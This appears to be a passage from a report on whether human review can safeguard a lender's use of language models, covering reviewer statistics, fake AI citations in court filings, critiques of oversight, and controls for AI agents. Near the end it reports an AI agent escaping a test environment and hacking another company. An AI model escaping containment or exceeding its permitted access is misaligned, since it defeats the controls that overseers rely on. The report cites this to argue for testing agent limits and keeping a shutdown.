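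If ProPublica's account is right, the review was badly designed as well as rushed, because without the patient's records even a doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim could not have judged whether the patient needed the test. If Cigna's account is right, its doctors had the codes and the policy, and the dispute is about whether checking those amounts to a medical decision. A lender in a similar dispute would need to show what information its officers had as well as how long they spent on each decision.

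### Agreement between reviewers

If two officers review the same drafts without conferring and often disagree, an applicant's result depends partly on who picks up the file. The simplest measure is the share of drafts on which they agree, but this looks high whenever most drafts are sound. Suppose two officers each review the same 100 drafts:

| | Officer B accepts | Officer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
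| **Officer A accepts** | 90 | 4 |
| **Officer A rejects** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 drafts. But each accepts 94% of drafts, so if both had decided at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figure is low because both officers rejected only two of the ten drafts that at least one of them rejected.

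A low kappa is often a sign of a vague criterion. If most of the disagreements concern "unstable income", the lender should define the term more clearly before it blames the officers. Two officers can also agree because they both believed the same misleading draft, so a high kappa doesn't show that they are right.

Kappa also changes with the share of wrong drafts. Two officers who independently reject 70% of wrong drafts and 2% of sound ones have a kappa of about 0.39 when 4% of the drafts are wrong and 0.50 when half are. The lender should therefore not compare a kappa from a training exercise with many wrong drafts to one from ordinary work.

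### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second officer assesses a finished file without seeing the model's draft, the first officer's notes or the decision, and someone else then compares the results. This is the closest the lender can get to the PCAOB's strongest test, and it can reveal types of error that nobody thought to seed.

Suppose senior officers re-review 500 random files that other officers have already checked, and find that the model's draft was wrong in 20 of them. The first officers had corrected 13 of the 20, so their detection rate was 65%. This rate comes from real mistakes rather than seeded ones, but with only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. At 12 minutes a file, the exercise takes 100 hours.

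The estimate is too high if both officers tend to miss the same things, such as a debt that appears once in a long bank statement. It can be too low if the lender counts every disagreement as an error. When two officers differ over whether income is stable, a third person should decide from the written criteria without knowing which officer held which view.

### Complaints and later corrections

Complaints reveal real harm but are a poor measure of how often it happens. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, a lender that wrongly refused 20 applicants a week would receive one complaint a week.

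Even people who complain may not get the error corrected the first time. One patient in ProPublica's report appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, but a second Cigna doctor upheld it. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. If Cigna had measured errors by counting successful internal appeals, it would have counted the original denial as correct.

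A lender can also learn from loans that go bad, but a sound approval can still end in default if the borrower loses their job. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### The evidence file

The quantity of records matters less than what they establish. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case, and the two sides still dispute how its doctors reviewed claims. A lender could show a supervisor a much shorter file:

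| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Design | The dated procedure, the errors it should catch, and the results of the test without a time limit |
| Officers | Training, authority to override, number of files and time allowed |
| Seeded errors | Every planted error with its type, date and result; the detection rate with its interval; proof that no test file led to a real decision |
| Blind re-review | How the lender chose the files, every disagreement, and who settled it |
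| Routine measures | Overrides by type, the spread of review times, kappa, complaints and later corrections |
| Failures | What each test found wrong, what the lender changed, and the result of the next test |

The lender should set the pass mark before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a mark it has already met. To be confident that officers catch more than 60% of errors, it would need them to catch at least 37 out of 50. Catching 35 would not be enough, because the confidence interval would start at 56%.

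The last row makes the rest more believable, because a file with no recorded failures would suggest that the tests were too easy. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, so a few recorded failures need not worry a supervisor.

The people who run the tests should also be objective. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should not rely on the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The loan officers' manager should not choose the seeded errors or mark the answers, because the results reflect the manager's own performance.

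### When to test again

A detection rate describes the conditions under which the lender measured it. Among the factors that the PCAOB tells auditors to consider are changes in the volume or nature of transactions, in key staff and in the process around a control. For the lender, four events should trigger a retest:

- *A new model version.* The new model may make fewer errors but harder ones. The old seeded errors may no longer resemble them, so the lender first has to collect some of the new model's mistakes through blind re-review.
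- *A changed prompt.* An instruction to write shorter summaries could turn wrong statements, which officers catch fairly well, into omissions, which they often miss.
- *A new type of case.* Officers who do well on salaried applicants may do badly when the lender starts accepting self-employed ones.
- *Higher volume.* If applications rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a week and the lender still has 200 officer hours for a full review, the time per file falls from six minutes to four.

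The lender should not combine the new results with the old ones, since a good record under the old conditions could hide a fall in performance. A small retest can also detect only large drops. If officers caught 35 of 50 seeded errors before the change and catch 30 of 50 after it, the difference could easily be due to chance. A drop to 25 would be just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

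A vendor may replace a model without telling its customers, and officers may gradually grow careless, so the lender should plant a few errors every week even when nothing seems to have changed. The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests so that staff can't predict them. If planted errors appeared only in the last week of each quarter, officers would soon learn to read carefully just in that week.

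## Deciding when human review is not enough

Some organisations had a review procedure, skilled reviewers and good reason to be careful, and still signed documents that cited invented sources. In other cases, reviewers follow the procedure properly but cannot tell whether the output is right. An organisation needs to recognise both situations before it makes review its main safeguard.

### Documents that a person signed

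Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which a party relied on material invented by AI, mostly false citations. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that the material was invented (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so it misses false citations that nobody noticed.

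The number of new cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. These figures may rise as more cases come to light. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, which suggests that lawyers have not become much more careful.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. Nobody had checked the decisions in a reliable source before filing. When the court questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. Their check failed because it relied on the same tool that had made the original error. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fake decisions.

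Penalties have grown since then. In March 2026, a US federal appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge Bush found that some of the cases were real but didn't discuss the point in question. The lawyers failed to read their sources properly, and checking that each case existed would have caught only the invented ones. The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever produced it, though it did not expressly find that these lawyers had used AI.

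A second check can fail too. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers for a US campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. They had presumably fixed the errors they knew about without checking the rest.

In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that anyone who signs a filing also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The court wanted one statewide rule to replace differing local ones. The rule, which took effect on 15 June, also lets courts penalise people without a lawyer (Insurance Journal, 2026). It makes careless signers easier to punish, but a lawyer can still sign without having read the cases.

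Consultants have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report by Deloitte on a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the report contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract of about A$440,000.

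In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Auditors would call this a failure of operation, because the firm had a procedure and its staff didn't follow it. The letter doesn't specify which check they skipped. The department also failed to catch the errors when it accepted the report. Emails released by DEWR show that it learned of them from a journalist, whom a welfare academic had contacted. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, as DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes.

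### The case against relying on review

Somebody could have caught the errors in these examples by opening the sources. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects more generally that people usually can't do what oversight policies require of them.

Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents Green examined, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that good evidence supports none of these approaches. A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions, and officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode a risk tool's advice to release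 defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

The second part of the argument is that when oversight doesn't work, allowing a controversial system because a person supervises it makes the system look acceptable without fixing anything. Agencies and vendors can then blame that person for the system's mistakes.

Green argues that an agency should first justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

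Most of Green's evidence predates today's language models and concerns predictions or facial matches. A judge can't check at the hearing whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but a loan officer can check an applicant's salary. Green's argument therefore applies more strongly to a recommendation based on a judgment that an applicant is a bad risk than to one based on a wrong figure. Later experiments on reviewers have had more mixed results than Green describes, but they give no reason to assume that a reviewer will catch most errors.

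Madeleine Elish calls this misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. A loan officer could easily end up in this position, because the officer's name is on the decision even though the lender chooses the model, decides what the officer sees and allows six minutes a file.

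Some regulators also think firms expect too much of individual reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article on Risk.net, reports that officials from the Bank of England and an international standard-setter called oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process. At the lender, one manager might be responsible for everything from the scanned payslip to the refusal letter, including the officers' workload.

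Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that industry participants told the Bank of England that the growing use of AI was straining human review. But the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that a working group in June still listed human review as a way to make generative AI explainable and transparent, alongside adversarial testing and documented decisions. The two positions are compatible if human review is one control among several.

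### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of review point out that a named person can answer for a decision, whereas software can't pay a fine or lose a licence. The court cases partly support this. The Tennessee lawyers are being penalised for their own failure, and other lawyers know it. But judges have been fining lawyers for fake citations since 2023, and hundreds of new cases still appear each quarter.

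It is also fairer to hold people accountable for work they control. A lawyer can spend another hour reading cases or decline to file the brief. A lender's officer with a target of ten files an hour can do neither, so the lender should also hold the manager who set the target responsible.

Another defence is that people notice circumstances the system wasn't built for. An officer may see that an applicant's salary stopped for two months because of parental leave and has since resumed. Green cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors by a tool that scored families for risk. The US judges could also override their tool, but they often made things worse when they did. The lender can check whether its officers cite a fact the model missed when they override it, and whether a second officer agrees without seeing the first one's decision. If officers cite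 nothing in the file for most overrides, they may be adding their own prejudices.

Many people also want a human to hear their case. Research cited by Green found that people consider decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. This is a good reason to involve a person even if accuracy doesn't improve. But an officer who only reads a draft doesn't give the applicant a hearing. A ten-minute call to each of the 600 applicants the model would refuse would take 100 hours a week, and would do more for them than a second signature. Offering a review only on request takes less staff time, but as Green notes, many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for one.

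The last reply is that review works when outputs are cheap to verify. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, matches common legal errors with the checks that catch them:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free online lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A court has since overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each decision |
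| The argument gives away something the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Only the first of these checks is quick and free, and software can do it for a whole brief. The Free Law Project's service compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Yet in more than 800 cases, lawyers could have looked up their citations but evidently didn't do so properly. Organisations should therefore automate the quick, free checks and save people's time for those that take longer or cost money.

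The more time-consuming checks will probably matter more as models improve. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A lawyer who checks only for invented cases would miss these errors.

### Four questions about a particular use

An organisation can decide whether review is enough by asking four questions about each use of the model.

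Human review can't be the main safeguard if the reviewer can't verify the output independently. The reviewer needs evidence that didn't come from the model and that could prove the output wrong. A loan officer can recalculate "repayments are 42% of income" from the payslips and bank statements, but nobody can check "this applicant will probably miss payments" until the loan has run for a year or two. Adding a second officer wouldn't help, because neither would have anything to check the prediction against.

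The organisation should check that reviewers have enough time by multiplying the number of outputs by the time a careful review takes in its own tests. At 14 minutes each, the lender's 2,000 drafts would need 467 hours a week, or about twelve full-time officers. If the lender has fewer officers, it should reduce the number of drafts they review and keep the 14 minutes for each.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is suitable only when errors are easy to reverse or do little harm. Otherwise the check has to come before the decision takes effect. To reverse an error, the organisation has to notice it in time and be able to put the person back where they were. A lender can approve a wrongly refused loan a month later, but the applicant may have lost the house by then. It also can't easily undo a loan that the borrower was never able to afford.

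If the law requires reasons that the model can't supply, the reasons that determine the decision have to come from a person or from a system the organisation can explain.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, having plenty of officers doesn't help if they can't tell whether a draft is right.

Some uses don't need a person to review every output. In their article for IAPP, Dinstein and Kim give the example of a chatbot that helps people find forms on a website. A wrong answer wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so occasional checks are enough. They also think constant human intervention in software that corrects noise and colour in photographs would probably introduce more errors than it removed.

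### Agents that act before anyone looks

The questions are harder to answer for an agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions. The lender might want an agent that requests missing documents from applicants, orders credit reports, calculates repayments, writes the decision letter and pays out the loan.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 30 steps for each application and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all of them correctly in only

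0.99³⁰ = 74%

of applications, assuming that errors are independent and that it doesn't correct them. An officer who sees only the final draft may find nothing wrong with it. If the agent ordered the credit report of another person with the same name, every later figure and sentence will agree with that report. By then, the agent may also have sent the applicant's details to the wrong address, which no review can undo.

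The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation by the international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggests several controls. Firms can prohibit an AI agent from taking some actions and require human approval for others, such as transactions above a certain value. They can keep the agent away from payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment. They can also log the agent's intermediate steps and the data it opened, and investigate reviewers who approve everything.

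In its final guidance in October, the board added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a suggestion from the June draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". This change was sensible because a manager can trust an experienced employee to query a strange instruction, but an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody expected.

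The lender has to be selective about what triggers a request for approval. If the agent asked for approval five times per application, the lender's officers would get 10,000 requests a week. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, and officers would soon approve requests without reading them. The lender could require approval only before the agent sends a decision or pays out money. For everything else, it can limit the agent's access, since an agent that can't use the payment system, for example, can't pay anyone by mistake.

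Such restrictions can also fail. The Express Tribune reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The lender should therefore test the agent's limits before relying on them and keep a way to shut it down, though a shutdown won't recall letters the agent has already sent.

### What to use instead

If review isn't enough, the lender can take the decision away from the language model. The model reads the documents and extracts facts, such as monthly income and existing debts, and a simple scoring formula makes the recommendation. A formula might start at 100 points and subtract:

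- 2 points for each percentage point by which repayments exceed 25% of income;
- 10 points for each salary missed in the past six months;
- 15 points for each loan payment missed in the past year.

The lender approves applicants who score at least 60. Someone whose repayments would take 42% of income, and who missed one loan payment but no salaries, gets

100 − (17 × 2) − 15 = 51

and the formula recommends refusal. The lender can calculate that the applicant would have scored 66 without the missed payment, so it doesn't need to rerun a language model 100 times to find out whether that payment mattered.

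This arrangement has drawbacks. The lender needs past loans to set the weights and staff to test them. The formula can also discriminate, for example if its factors count against people who have taken parental leave. It can't take account of a letter explaining the missed payment unless an officer reads the letter. If the language model fails to extract a car loan, the formula will treat the applicant as having none. The model must also extract only facts. If one of the fields is "income stable: yes or no", the language model is again making the judgement, which the formula then uses.

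A simple formula may predict repayment less well than a complex model. When other controls can't reduce the risk enough, the Financial Stability Board would have firms consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". The loss in performance may be smaller than a lender expects. In one of the board's case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it didn't consistently outperform the existing non-AI model, and kept the existing one. The machine-learning model wasn't a language model, but a lender should run the same comparison before assuming that the complex system is better.

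Rule-based checks are a cheaper addition. Software can search the bank statements for regular payments of similar size to the same recipient and flag any that the model didn't list as a debt. Such a check would have caught the $180 car loan in the 9 March file. It would also flag rent and gym memberships, so someone has to sort through the false alarms and update the rules. The rules won't find a debt that the applicant repays in cash.

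A lender can also limit what it uses the model for, as EU regulators have proposed for medicines manufacturers. It could have the model only check an officer's finished decision for contradictions, or use the model only for applicants with a regular salary. Either limit would remove much of the time saving, and staff may gradually go back to using the model for everything.

The remaining option is not to use a language model. If officers need 12 minutes to assess a file without one, 2,000 files a week take 400 hours, or ten full-time officers. Officers also make mistakes, so the lender should measure how often they do before it treats unaided work as the safe choice.

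### Applying the questions to the lender

The lender's model does several jobs, and the answers differ between them.

| Job | Can an officer verify it? | Does it fit the hours? | Can the lender reverse an error? | Can it give the true reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures | Yes, from the documents | Only with automatic checks first | Yes, before the decision | No reasons needed |
| Recommending refusal over a fixed limit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if an officer confirms the figures |
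| Recommending refusal for "unstable income" | Only in part | Only with more staff | Partly | Doubtful |
| Recommending approvals that nobody reads | Yes, but nobody does | No | Often not | No |
| Sending decisions and paying out loans | Yes, before the agent acts | Yes, with few approval points | Often not | Depends on who decided |

The lender should keep the model for extraction and stop using its recommendations. Ordinary code can then apply the 45% limit and the minimum income to all 2,000 applications. This is also fairer, since no applicant would face the limit only because the model recommended refusal for another reason.

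Suppose 400 applications a week fail a fixed limit. Officers spend eight minutes on each, or 53 hours in total, confirming the figures and looking for anything the model left out. Another 200 applications have irregular income, and officers assess these from the documents, without a draft, at 12 minutes each, or 40 hours in total. The code provisionally approves the other 1,400. Officers spend 30 hours checking 300 of these as before, and 7 hours checking another 70 in which the software found an unexplained regular payment.

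The total is 130 hours a week, about the same as under the tiered procedure when officers review the model's full drafts and check every refusal for omissions. The change therefore saves no officer time, and the lender has to pay for the new software. But the lender can now give the rule it actually applied in its letters, including those to applicants whose files no officer read. In the EU, those 1,030 unread approvals still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the system probably remains high-risk under the AI Act.

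If the lender wants to keep the model's recommendations on applicants with unstable income, it should adapt Green's first stage and justify them in writing before continuing. The justification should state what the recommendations add, how many errors officers catch in this type of draft, and which result would end their use. Someone outside the lending department should approve it. If officers then fail the agreed detection test, the lender should remove the recommendations and have officers assess these applicants from the applicants' documents.
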